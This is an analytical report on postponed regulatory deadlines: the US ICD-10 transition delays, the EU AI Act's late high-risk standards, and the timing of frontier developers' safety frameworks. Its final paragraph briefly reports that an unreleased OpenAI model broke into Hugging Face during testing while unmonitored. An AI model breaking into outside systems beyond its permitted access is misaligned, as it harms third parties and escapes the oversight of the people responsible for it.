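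An organisation usually began with an impact assessment, a list of the systems, policies and business partners that the switch would affect. It then changed its software, trained its staff and tested the result internally. The last step was external testing, in which doctors and hospitals sent trial claims to insurers, often through clearinghouses (companies that pass claims along).

Everyone had to switch to the new codes on the same day. Insurers had programmed their systems to accept only old codes for treatment before the compliance date and only new codes for treatment after it. A doctor who was ready a year early could not use the new codes to get paid.

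### How the date moved

In August 2008 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed switching to ICD-10 on 1 October 2011. After receiving more than 3,000 comments, it set the date at 1 October 2013 in its final rule of January 2009. ICD-10 depended on an updated format for electronic claims, called Version 5010, and HHS had concluded that organisations would need at least two years between starting to test that format with each other and switching to ICD-10.

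During the move to Version 5010, software suppliers delivered late and insurers interpreted the format in different ways. Doctors complained that other government programmes were taking up their time and money, and surveys suggested that many would not be ready. On 16 February 2012 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, announced a postponement, according to Medical Economics' *ICD-10 readiness*. HHS's *Administrative Simplification* (2012) set the new date at 1 October 2014.

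The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs public health insurance for older people, confirmed in early 2013 that this date would not change, according to Health Data Management's *ICD-10 Readiness Survey Results*. But Congress overruled it. On 1 April 2014, six months before the planned switch, a law mainly about Medicare payments to doctors barred HHS from requiring ICD-10 before 1 October 2015. The one-sentence provision gives no reason for the delay.

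The law also set no new date. Some organisations expected a delay of more than a year, while others thought they could use either set of codes from October 2014. That August, HHS's *Administrative Simplification* (2014) set the date as 1 October 2015, the earliest the law allowed.

### Preparation after each postponement

The Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange (WEDI), an industry group that advises HHS, ran the readiness surveys. Its members include insurers, software suppliers and healthcare providers (hospitals and doctors' practices). The table shows the providers' answers. The figures come from HHS; Becker's Hospital Review, *Survey Shows Providers Far Behind in ICD-10 Planning*; Daley (2014), *WEDI ICD-10 Update*; HIT Consultant (2014); Healthcare IT News, *WEDI survey*; and Electronic Health Reporter, *WEDI survey suggests mixed industry ICD-10 readiness*.

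| Survey | Providers answering | Impact assessment | External testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | 2,140 | Nearly half did not know when they would finish | About half did not know when they would start |
| February 2013 | 778 | About one in six had finished | About half did not know when they would start |
| October 2013 | 196 | About half had finished | About half expected to start in early 2014 |
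| August 2014 | 324 | Over half had finished | About 35% had started |
| February 2015 | 796 | About 33% had finished | 25% had started |

Sebelius announced the first postponement in the same month as the first survey, so there is no clean measurement of progress before the announcement. A year later, providers had made little progress. *When it comes to ICD-10* (Evans, 2013) reports that many respondents told WEDI the postponement had led them to turn to other priorities, such as electronic health records. HHS also thought organisations had probably slowed or stopped work after the announcement.

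Providers seem to have caught up somewhat during 2013, while CMS was insisting on the 2014 date. But far fewer answered in October than in February, and those further ahead may have been more willing to reply.

After Congress intervened, two-thirds of providers in the August 2014 survey said they had slowed their work or put it on hold, according to FierceHealthcare's *ICD-10 struggles continue to plague providers*. Insurers kept going, and more than half had begun external testing, up from less than a quarter in the previous survey, according to Health Data Management's *Survey Shows Providers Making Little ICD-10 Progress*. Most insurers had already spent heavily and had teams in place, so stopping would have saved them less.

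The share of surveyed providers that had finished an impact assessment fell from just over half in August to 33 percent in February 2015, but the number rose from about 165 of 324 to about 263 of 796. A finished assessment stays finished, so the percentage fell because the second survey reached many more providers that were behind.

The fall in external testing could have the same cause. In June 2015 almost 75 percent of hospitals and health systems had started or completed external testing, against about 20 percent of physician practices, according to Healthcare Innovation's *WEDI*. If these rates stayed constant while hospitals went from 50 to 30 percent of a sample made up only of hospitals and practices, the overall rate would fall from 47.5 to 36.5 percent, a slightly larger drop than WEDI found. WEDI may be right that the delay harmed external testing, but the percentages don't show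 it.

The two-thirds figure is better evidence of waiting, because providers reported directly on a change in their own work, so it doesn't depend on comparing two different samples. It still has weaknesses. Daley, who chaired WEDI and worked for an insurer, told a federal committee that an earlier survey in the series was not statistically valid and that its respondents were probably more advanced than average. Providers that were behind also had an obvious reason to blame the government's change of date.

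Some providers would have been late even without the postponements. In a CMS survey from late 2011, before any postponement, 26 percent said they were at risk of missing the 2013 date. Respondents to later surveys also blamed staff shortages, late software and other regulations. The postponements probably slowed work that was already behind schedule, but the surveys can't show by how much.

Small practices were the least prepared as the October 2015 deadline approached. In June, fewer than half expected to be ready, compared with 90 percent of hospitals and health systems, according to FierceHealthcare's *Most physician practices not ready for ICD-10*. The 2011 survey had found no significant difference between practice settings, so the gap may have opened during the delays. But that survey covered only 404 providers and could have missed an existing difference.

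The two postponements also made the third date less credible. In early 2015, more than half of responses from suppliers, insurers and providers listed uncertainty about further delays as a main obstacle, according to HIT Consultant (2015). This fits the earlier prediction that repeated short postponements encourage waiting.

### What delay cost those who were ready

HHS estimated the cost of each one-year delay. The table gives its low and high figures in millions of dollars.

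| | Delay to 2014 | Delay to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurers and plan administrators | 530–2,698 | 547–2,786 |
| Hospitals and large practices | 409–3,728 | 422–3,849 |
| State Medicaid agencies | 83–145 | 169–182 |
| Medicare | 5–10 | 21–32 |
| Total, including students in the first column | 1,031–6,586 | 1,161–6,850 |

HHS assumed that a year's delay would add 10 to 30 percent to what insurers, hospitals and large practices had already spent or budgeted for the switch. It expected a hospital with more than 400 beds to spend between $1.85 million and $6.16 million, so a delay would add between $185,000 and $1.85 million. The percentages came from a small poll by Edifecs, a health software company. HHS agreed with a critic that the poll was weak but had no other data.

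Much of the cost came from redoing finished work. Insurers that had programmed their systems to accept the new codes in October 2014 had to reprogram them to take the old ones for another year. Organisations also had to extend contracts, keep project staff, and test again on their 2015 systems. One group of ten hospitals expected its training bill to rise from $300,000 to $450,000, according to a newspaper report that Kusnoor and colleagues cite. Unlike the firm in the earlier worked example, these organisations had to pay for rework despite reading the text correctly.

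A late postponement also cost more than an early one. Medicare's estimate of the cost of a delay roughly tripled between 2012 and 2014 because the programme was much closer to being ready. HHS reused its 2012 figures for insurers and hospitals, so those estimates hardly changed and may be too low for 2014.

However, HHS may have overstated how many organisations were ready. It wrote that most had already set up and tested their systems when Congress acted. Yet in a June 2014 survey of medical coders that HHS cites, only 13 percent said they had been prepared for that October's deadline.

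In 2012, HHS treated the first delay's cost to practices with fewer than 50 doctors as negligible, because few had spent much on preparing, and it expected these practices to benefit. If 12 to 26 percent of providers had missed the 2013 date, insurers would have returned their claims, and some doctors would have had to borrow money to stay open. HHS estimated that avoiding this would save $3.6 billion to $7.9 billion, which on average was more than the delay would cost. But the saving depended on providers using the extra year to prepare. HHS agreed with a commenter that the delay would otherwise only postpone the disruption.

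### The switch in October 2015

Many people expected trouble. In *Lessons Learned*, Andy Slavitt (2016) recalls that when he was head of CMS, a physicians' representative told him that half of the country's doctors might not be ready. Others compared the switch to the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

Little went wrong with payments. CMS's *ICD-10 Transition Moves Forward* (2015) reported that Medicare received 4.6 million claims a day from 1 to 27 October, the same as before. It denied 10.1 percent of the claims it processed, compared with the usual 10 percent. Those figures were early, since hospitals often take weeks to submit claims, but LogixHealth (2016) reported a denial rate of 9.9 percent for the whole quarter. At Emdeon, a large clearinghouse, rejections spiked during October and then fell. By the end of the month, 99.9 percent of the claims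 that needed new codes had them, according to Health Data Management's *New ICD-10 Metrics Released*.

These results are hard to reconcile with the June survey, in which fewer than half of practices expected to be ready. If many practices had been unable to submit claims, the daily number of Medicare claims should have fallen. Some practices probably finished in the last three months, once they believed the date would not move again. Others may have had less to do than they thought because their software suppliers had made most of the changes, much as website owners got quantum-resistant encryption through OpenSSL.

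Medicare also made the switch easier. The Hospitalist reported that, for the first year, Medicare didn't deny claims just because a code was too vague, as long as it came from the right family. The denial rate is therefore weak evidence of how accurately doctors used the new codes.

The switch to ICD-10 had drawbacks that payment figures don't show. In February 2016, hospital coders were still about 20 percent less productive than an earlier sample had been under ICD-9, according to a study that Kusnoor and colleagues cite. In a survey of 17,236 doctors that year, 24 percent said ICD-10 had reduced their revenue, while 70 percent saw little or no effect. Their review found too little evidence to establish whether the switch was harmful or beneficial overall.

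Stanley Nachimson, a consultant and former CMS official, gave the two extensions much of the credit for making the transition easier and said most organisations had used the time well, according to Health Data Management's *Delays in ICD-10 Made Transition Easier, CMS Vet Says*. Medicare ran useful trials in early 2015, after the switch would otherwise have happened. In one round, it accepted 81 percent of the test claims, and most of the rejections were unrelated to ICD-10, according to HIT Consultant (2015).

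Nachimson's view is compatible with the surveys, since two-thirds of providers could have slowed down in 2014 and still been better prepared in October 2015 than they would have been a year earlier. But nobody can know how a switch in 2013 or 2014 would have gone. CMS might have offered the same leniency then, and providers might have rushed to finish too.

### When only the date is uncertain

The case suggests that settling a standard's text is not enough to make organisations start early. Early adopters of ICD-10 got almost nothing from it before the compliance date. In the worked example's terms, organisations ran no risk of misreading the standard and lost nothing by going without it for a year, so building at once cost 100 and waiting cost 90.9. If the government then moved the date, an organisation that had already spent 100 would pay another 10 to 30. Each postponement therefore rewarded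 organisations that had waited and gave the others a reason to wait next time.

The same reasoning should apply to AI work that is useful only once a rule takes effect, such as setting up software to file reports in an official format. Repeated postponement should delay this work more than it delays safety testing, which helps a developer straight away.

Keeping the codes stable also took effort. The committee that maintains them made its last regular update in October 2011 and then added codes only for new diseases and technologies. In 2012, HHS rejected a two-year delay partly because the committee would probably have had to end this freeze and release thousands of changes. Medicare estimated that reprogramming just one of its systems would cost $1 million or more. A long enough postponement can therefore make a settled standard uncertain again. Firms facing the EU's postponed duties for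 high-risk AI, by contrast, have had unfinished standards from the start.

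## European standards for high-risk AI systems

The AI Act set a deadline for meeting its requirements on high-risk systems while a committee was still writing the standards that explain how to meet them. The standards fell so far behind schedule that the EU postponed the deadline.

The duties cover stand-alone systems used in areas such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) puts the share of EU AI companies that develop high-risk systems at 10 to 20 percent. It cites a Commission estimate of 5 to 15 percent of providers and a survey of 113 providers by the German AI Association and others that found 33 percent. The survey dates from 2022, before the Act's text was final.

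### How the dates slipped

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025, 23 months later. The median time from request to finished standard was 28.5 months, according to a 2017 CEN document cited by Kilian and colleagues. EN 18286, the quality management standard, appeared a little over three years after the request. That was more than a year past the deadline but close to the recent average for harmonised standards. A company that knew how long such standards usually take had reason to doubt the deadline from the start.

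The committee also had to write its own standard because it couldn't simply adopt an existing one. For example, the international guide to AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, deals mainly with risks to the organisation that uses it, whereas the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. More than 300 experts from over 20 countries took part in the committee's work.

In early 2025 the Commission was preparing to extend the deadline to August of that year. But the committee's public work programme already forecast votes on several central standards for the summer and autumn of 2026, and the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Kilian and colleagues wrote that the EU might postpone the duties as a last resort but that companies couldn't count on it. The EU did later postpone them.

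CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures the two bodies adopted in October 2025. They asked the committee to have a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts, and aimed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They also decided to skip the formal vote on a draft if the public enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version, which the committee would start preparing as soon as it had published the first.

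If the committee skips the formal vote, it publishes the enquiry draft more or less unchanged, while a revision that answers the comments is already in preparation. Companies can then rely more on the draft and less on the published standard. The committee put EN 18286 to a formal vote anyway.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties themselves, as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the member states' governments followed on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the duties were originally due to start. In the eight months between the proposal and the law taking effect, companies had to plan for two possible start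 dates.

The duties for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

### Which standards are ready

By December 2026 the Commission appears to have cited only one AI standard in the Official Journal, EN 18286. The citation came in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. The table compares the committee's forecasts from early 2025, as Kilian and colleagues report them, with the latest known stage of four standards. The entries for cybersecurity and logging come from the catalogue pages iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026). (The letters "prEN" mark a draft.)

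| Subject | Vote forecast in early 2025 | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 29 July 2026 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 30 September 2026 | Apparently still a draft |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 15 July 2026 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | End of 2025 | Draft in July 2026 |

The vote on EN 18286 closed seven weeks earlier than the committee had forecast. The forecasts for cybersecurity and logging were too optimistic, but all four forecasts were more realistic than the Commission's deadline.

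Counts of published standards can overstate how much is ready. Before the postponement, *Help Europe Lead in AI*, an open letter from the European Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, counted 15 published standards out of 45. But CEN-CENELEC did not publish its first standard in support of the Act, EN 18286, until July 2026. The 15 were probably background documents, such as international standards on terminology, and gave companies no presumption of conformity. The letter used the count to show how little was ready, and if anything it understated the shortage.

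### The time and money companies expected to need

For a study published in March 2025, Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that intended to follow the high-risk standards. The organisations had between 5 and 4,000 staff and included the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. At the time, the researchers expected the Commission to cite the standards around the beginning of 2026, which would have left companies six to eight months to comply.

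Most of the companies called this impractical. They estimated that complying with a single standard, such as the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, typically takes 12 months, even with outside help. *Making digital regulation work*, an article about the study on the OECD's AI policy website, gives a range of 6 to 12 months, which suggests a smaller shortfall. ISO/IEC 27001 is also an imperfect guide, because companies usually adopt it to get a certificate from an outside auditor, and the audit adds time. But the committee was planning about 35 standards. Complying with them would probably take a company longer than complying with one, though not 35 times as long, because they overlap.

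Companies expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10 to 20 percent of the founders' or managers' time. One medical technology company put the cost of certification above €200,000, and legal technology companies reported €200,000 to €300,000 a year. These sums would be a heavy burden for a startup with fewer than 20 employees. But most are forecasts made before anyone had seen the final text of the standards, and they may include testing and record-keeping that a careful company would have paid for anyway.

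In the study, startups that were already growing and sold to several high-risk industries had been aligning their work with the expected standards since mid-2023. Only the Commission's request existed then, so they can't have been responding to a clear draft. They may have expected customers or investors to ask about compliance. Younger startups put the work off and blamed the lack of clear timelines and detailed guidance, but they were also short of money and staff, so many would probably have put it off anyway. Some healthcare companies were more confident because EU rules on medical devices had already made them set up similar procedures.

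Some kinds of work were easier to start than others. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its AI systems but didn't know which methods of validating their performance would be acceptable. Other companies were unsure what evidence on bias and robustness they would need. This fits the earlier prediction that companies begin with work that any version of a standard would require. This is worrying for safety because tests for bias and robustness are more likely to reveal a dangerous fault than a description of the development process.

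Few of the companies helped write the standards, and the rest couldn't read the drafts. Smaller companies said they lacked the staff and knowledge to take part.

### Preparing, avoiding and putting off

For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed representatives of companies and civil society groups in 15 sessions in September and October 2025, and held a workshop with 15 participants. The interviews took place just before the Commission proposed the postponement, when companies were already asking for one.

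Several companies had prepared for the Act. Empion, which makes AI for human resources, said it had analysed risks, validated its systems and built in safeguards early. It also said documentation had always been part of its engineering practice, so it would have done some of this work without the Act, but how much can't be determined from the interview. Larger companies reported setting up formal compliance systems across departments.

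Companies that were already regulated often had less left to do. The German bank N26 estimated that the conformity assessment the Act requires overlaps by about 90 percent with existing banking rules, and complained about having to document the same work twice. For such a company, waiting for the AI standards delays documentation more than safety work.

The head of compliance at Tiplu, a medical software company, had spent about a year and a half working with a developer to turn the Act into internal processes. But she also asked "what do we actually need to do already, and what should we postpone", and pointed out that the company could spend the money on innovation. This is fairly direct evidence of waiting in the strict sense, because the lack of guidance led her to question work the company had already begun to plan. Tiplu is only one company, though, and she did not name a safeguard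 it had shelved.

Other companies limited their use of high-risk AI or avoided it. Avoidance can make people safer if it keeps a badly tested system off the market, but it can also block a useful safeguard. One interviewee, Carsten Kraus, described a system that would monitor the face of a person at a machine and stop the machine in an emergency. He expected smaller customers to hesitate because they were unsure whether EU law allowed it. A finished standard would help only if it resolved that uncertainty, which may instead come from the law itself or from the missing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

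Hacker and colleagues also report "calculated non-compliance", in which companies deliberately put off full implementation until authorities exist to enforce the Act. This did not yet breach the high-risk duties, which had not taken effect. Because these companies are waiting for enforcement rather than for standards, publishing the standards would not be enough to make them act. Another group of companies described their products in ways that made the Act seem less relevant, and put off deciding how to classify the products.

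An interviewee from an industrial engineering company described a middle course, in which companies meet some basic requirements and assume that penalties will then be mild. The interviewee thought this was the wrong approach but saw it as one option companies were weighing.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

Neither study can show how common each response was, because the researchers chose participants to cover a range of views, not to represent all AI companies. Hacker and colleagues also illustrate responses with quotations instead of counting them. The second study included civil society groups as well as companies, so the number of companies is smaller than the number of interviews.

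The studies also have close ties to the industry. Robert Kilian, an author of both, sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. His co-author Dominik Ebel also worked at CertifAI, and Linda Jäck worked at the General Catalyst Institute, a policy organisation linked to a venture capital firm. The German AI Association supported the second study and gave the researchers access to its networks, so the two samples may overlap.

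An industry association has an interest in showing that companies can't meet a deadline. CertifAI's interest is harder to judge, because a testing company benefits when rules apply and customers need tests. The second study is somewhat protected against bias, because the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, commissioned it and two of its three authors are professors with no stated industry post. It also quotes critics of a delay at length.

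The interviews also can't show whether a readable draft makes companies start work. The draft of EN 18286 became public only at the end of October 2025, so most companies in both studies were talking about a text they had never read. Their answers can only show how companies behave when a standard has been announced but they haven't seen the text.

Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) collected the survey answers for *From Obligation to Specification* in early 2026, after that draft had come out. Participants considered the Act highly relevant, but their organisations often had no systematic way to turn its duties into project requirements or keep evidence that they had met them. Only 15 people answered the survey. The ten experts interviewed beforehand came from the researchers' own network, and half were academics. Because the study was partly about whether practitioners would accept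 AI tools for compliance work, it may have attracted people with an interest in such tools.

The result doesn't show that organisations were waiting, because an organisation that never intended to set up such a system would give the same answers. Asking the same companies the same questions before and after the postponement would be a better test. WEDI's surveys of American healthcare providers came closer to this, although their samples changed. These European studies all predate July 2026, so they can't show whether the new dates slowed companies down.

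### Customers who ask for proof

Some companies couldn't wait because their customers had begun asking about the Act. A small legal technology company told Hacker and colleagues that customers already wanted to know whether it was taking the Act into account and what it could do so far. Tiplu received similar questions from compliance and data protection officers. It had also seen tenders that called for a product to meet all legal requirements that might apply, now or in the future.

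Such a clause pressures a supplier to comply but doesn't specify how. Tiplu's head of compliance thought that few buyers knew much about the subject yet. A supplier could promise compliance in general terms and win the contract without running any extra tests. A published standard would give buyers something specific to ask for, much as the Wi-Fi Alliance's logo did, so customer demand and a finished standard probably work better together than either does alone.

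Sharma, in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, argues that the postponement hardly affects this pressure, because contract renewals and supplier reviews follow their own timetable and buyers still have to explain internally why they can safely use a product. Sharma, who founded the firm Move78 International, offers this as a professional opinion and gives no figures. He also warns that, despite this pressure, some suppliers may treat the extra time as a reason to put off gathering evidence.

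Kilian and colleagues found that some suppliers outside the AI Act's scope planned to follow the high-risk standards because their customers might have to. Defence companies, which the Act largely excludes, saw a possible competitive advantage in doing so.

But the effect depends on who the customers are. Large buyers have compliance departments that can send questionnaires and check the answers. According to Hacker and colleagues, smaller buyers may give up on AI, and buyers in general increasingly turn to large suppliers they assume are compliant. A small supplier may then lose the sale whether or not it has done the work. This weakens its reason to start early unless it can prove its compliance cheaply, which a cited standard is meant to make possible.

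### The exemption for systems already on sale

Article 111 of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market or in use before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. Postponing the duties also moved the cut-off for the exemption, which gave companies 16 more months to launch stand-alone systems that would be exempt.

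American truck buyers responded to a similar exemption by buying early, but there is no good evidence so far that AI companies are launching early. The companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed said development took longer because every legal and compliance check added another round of work. The closest sign of strategic timing concerns a separate transitional rule for general-purpose models. A legal technology company wanted to know whether adapting a model for each new country would create a "new" model and end its grace period. The company was clearly planning around a cut-off date, but it didn't say that it had brought a launch forward.

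It may be too early to tell. Truck sales surged in roughly the seven months before the new limits, and an equivalent rush before December 2027 would begin in May 2027.

The exemption is probably less useful for AI than for trucks. A truck keeps the same engine for years, while AI developers change their systems often, and a significant change ends the exemption. Customers who ask for proof of compliance may also reject a system that is exempt only because of its launch date. A company therefore has the strongest reason to rush its launch if the system will need few changes and its customers rarely ask for such proof.

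The exemption could also discourage safety improvements for as long as a system stays in use. Suppose that in November 2027 a company launches software for screening job applicants, and later finds that it unfairly rejects older people. A thorough redesign might count as a significant change and make all the duties apply at once, so the company might settle for a small correction instead. No interviewee described such a case, since the duties haven't started.

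### The dispute over the postponement

Companies that wanted a delay argued that they couldn't reasonably comply without standards. A legal technology company told Hacker and colleagues that standards were the main way for small firms to avoid large legal bills, and that the standards would arrive in the same month as the duties. In its letter, the European Digital SME Alliance wrote that small firms had to either guess what compliance meant and risk expensive failures, or stop innovating. It asked for a delay until at least August 2027. Bitkom, a German industry association, asked for 24 more months in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that European banks also welcomed the delay.

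The facts mostly support the main argument. EN 18286 came out three weeks before the original start date, and the Commission cited it ten weeks after that date. No provider could have used a cited standard on the first day. Providers could have proved compliance in their own way, but this favours companies with large legal departments. The argument is weaker for duties that other laws already imposed, or that companies could largely understand from the Act itself, such as keeping technical documentation.

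Before the postponement, Empion complained that companies that took the Act seriously were at a disadvantage because they had to spend heavily while others ignored it. A delay prolongs that disadvantage. HHS estimated what the ICD-10 delays cost organisations that were ready, but there is no similar estimate for the AI Act. Unlike those organisations, a company that has tested its hiring software for errors already benefits from the work. Its main loss is that competitors can keep selling without the same costs until December 2027.

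Jürgen Bering, of the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, feared that a delay would ease the pressure and lead to the same discussion a year later. He also thought a delay was unnecessary because authorities usually enforce new rules gently and would lack staff at first, so honest companies had little to fear. He argued that a formal delay would stop authorities from acting even against deliberate and serious violations. Michael Kolain, of the campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, suggested at most a period of lenient enforcement for small and medium-sized companies.

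Bering's argument about serious violations is the best reason to prefer lenient enforcement to a delay. But under lenient enforcement, careful companies would have to rely on the authorities' restraint while knowing that they might be breaking the law. It could also reward companies willing to take that risk. The EU might have reduced both problems by delaying only the duties that depended most on missing standards.

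Both campaigners also blamed the industry for the delay it was complaining about. Kolain accused large technology companies of raising objections at the last minute and then citing the lost time to demand a later start. This is possible, since companies take part in the drafting committee, but standard-setting is usually slow, which could explain most of the delay.

Supporters of a delay denied that companies would do less work if given more time. The software company SAP said it would not tell its teams to stop and relax, but would use the time to explain its technology to regulators and learn what they expected. SAP has the staff to do this. AI companies may well respond unevenly, as American insurers and healthcare providers did after the second ICD-10 delay, with small firms slowing down most unless their customers keep asking for proof.

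The new dates may also be too early for some standards. The next table shows how long companies have between a standard's citation and the start of the duties. Its last row assumes that the committee publishes the remaining standards at the end of December 2026, as CEN and CENELEC planned, and that the Commission again takes three months to cite them.

| Standards and start dates | Citation | Time before duties for stand-alone systems | Time before duties for AI in products |
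|---|---|---|---|
| All standards, as expected in March 2025, old dates | Early 2026 | 6–8 months | 18–20 months |
| EN 18286, old dates | October 2026 | None (10 weeks late) | 9.5 months |
| EN 18286, new dates | October 2026 | 13.5 months | 21.5 months |
| Remaining standards, new dates | End of March 2027 | 8 months | 16 months |

Companies now have slightly more time for quality management than the 12 months they said they needed. For the remaining standards, providers of stand-alone systems would have eight months, which is no longer than the period they called impractical in 2025. They could start three months earlier, when the text is published, but the Commission might refuse to cite it. If the committee publishes six months late, providers would have only about two months after citation.

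This gives companies a reason to expect a second postponement, and some will probably plan on one. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the delay leaves the Act's excessive demands in place. Civil society groups, however, urged EU leaders in November 2026 to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As long as both sides keep campaigning, companies can't treat December 2027 as certain. Those that act only to comply have the most to gain from waiting for the outcome.

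## Safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

Developers of the most capable AI models started publishing *frontier safety frameworks* in September 2023, about two years before any law required it. A framework is a developer's policy on how it tests for and limits severe risks from these models, such as help with making biological weapons. California and the EU have since written such frameworks into their rules. The dates and contents of the frameworks offer some evidence of whether developers were preparing for a law, responding to public pressure or acting on their own view of the risks.

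Most frameworks consist of if-then promises. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests new models for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such framework, grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". The third level is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It includes filters on users' questions and the model's answers, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anthropic defined this level in detail but left the higher ones largely open until it knew more about future models (Anthropic, 2026).

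### Frameworks and outside events

The table lists five developers' first frameworks and main revisions alongside events that might explain them. Most of the framework dates come from OpenAI (2023), Future of Life Institute (2025), the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Date | Frameworks | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
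| July 2023 | | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic, first version | Eight more companies make the White House commitments |
| November 2023 | | First AI Safety Summit, in the UK |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first version | Sixteen companies make safety commitments at a summit in Seoul |
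| September 2024 | | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | |
| November–December 2024 | | First and second drafts of the EU code of practice |
| February 2025 | Meta, first version; xAI, draft; Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Deadline for the Seoul commitments, at a summit in Paris |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | Third draft of the EU code |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | |
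| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | |
| July 2025 | Meta, version 1.1 | Final EU code |
| August 2025 | xAI, final version | AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | California enacts SB 53 |
| January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | |
| April 2026 | Meta, version 2; Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | |
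| May 2026 | OpenAI, separate compliance framework | |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite | European Commission's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models begins |

Anthropic also made four smaller revisions between April and July 2026, according to the version list on its website.

### Three explanations for the dates

Developers' own views of risk best explain the earliest frameworks, and a summit deadline explains most of the others. Expected legislation explains some later revisions but few of the frameworks' original versions.

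Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, while the EU was still negotiating how the AI Act should regulate general-purpose models. The European Parliament had proposed duties for developers of such models in June, so Anthropic may have had a draft law in mind. But Anthropic writes that it hoped policies like its own would become industry standards or inform future laws, which suggests that it wanted to influence the rules more than to comply with a particular draft.

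The veto of California's SB 1047 is a rough test of whether companies were writing safety frameworks because they expected the bill to pass. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and hire outside auditors. If the bill was their reason, they should have slowed down after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Anthropic instead published a major revision of its framework 16 days later, and Meta, which had opposed the bill, published its first framework the following February. But regulation was still a prospect after the veto, since the first draft of the EU code came out in November 2024.

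Expected law better explains the timing of some later frameworks. The final EU code, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess. Google DeepMind added this risk to its framework ten weeks later. xAI replaced its draft framework with a final version 18 days after the AI Act's duties began. Meta published version 1.1 of its framework four days after the final code, but it refused to sign the code that week, so the timing is probably a coincidence.

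In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12, which implies that at most about five had one at the start of the year. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, already counted 12 in March. About seven companies therefore published their first framework within roughly three months of each other, around the deadline.

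A year later, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, still counted twelve companies with public frameworks. The final EU code and SB 53 had appeared in the meantime, but neither seems to have added a company to the list. This is good but not conclusive evidence for the deadline. The EU code requires signatories to give their framework to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, so some companies may have written frameworks that outsiders haven't seen.

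Summits may also explain why Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul meeting opened. They explain the two earlier frameworks less well. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered testing and security but didn't ask for a framework, and OpenAI published its framework several weeks after the UK summit ended.

The deadline also did not get every company to publish a framework. Twenty companies had made the Seoul commitments by March 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have published no framework, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. IBM and Samsung published other documents. The only penalty for missing the deadline was bad publicity, which probably matters less to companies that get little public attention.

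**Developers' own views of risk** are the most plausible reason Anthropic and OpenAI went first, although a reputation for safety may also help them win customers and recruit staff. These views could also help explain Mistral's absence. Mistral faced the same summit deadline and EU law as Meta, but the Future of Life Institute reports that its leaders consistently downplay severe risks and sometimes dismiss them. Companies' views of risk can't explain why so many published in the same few weeks of 2025, since they are unlikely to have all become worried at once.

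OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to rewrite its framework fits this explanation well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level of hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

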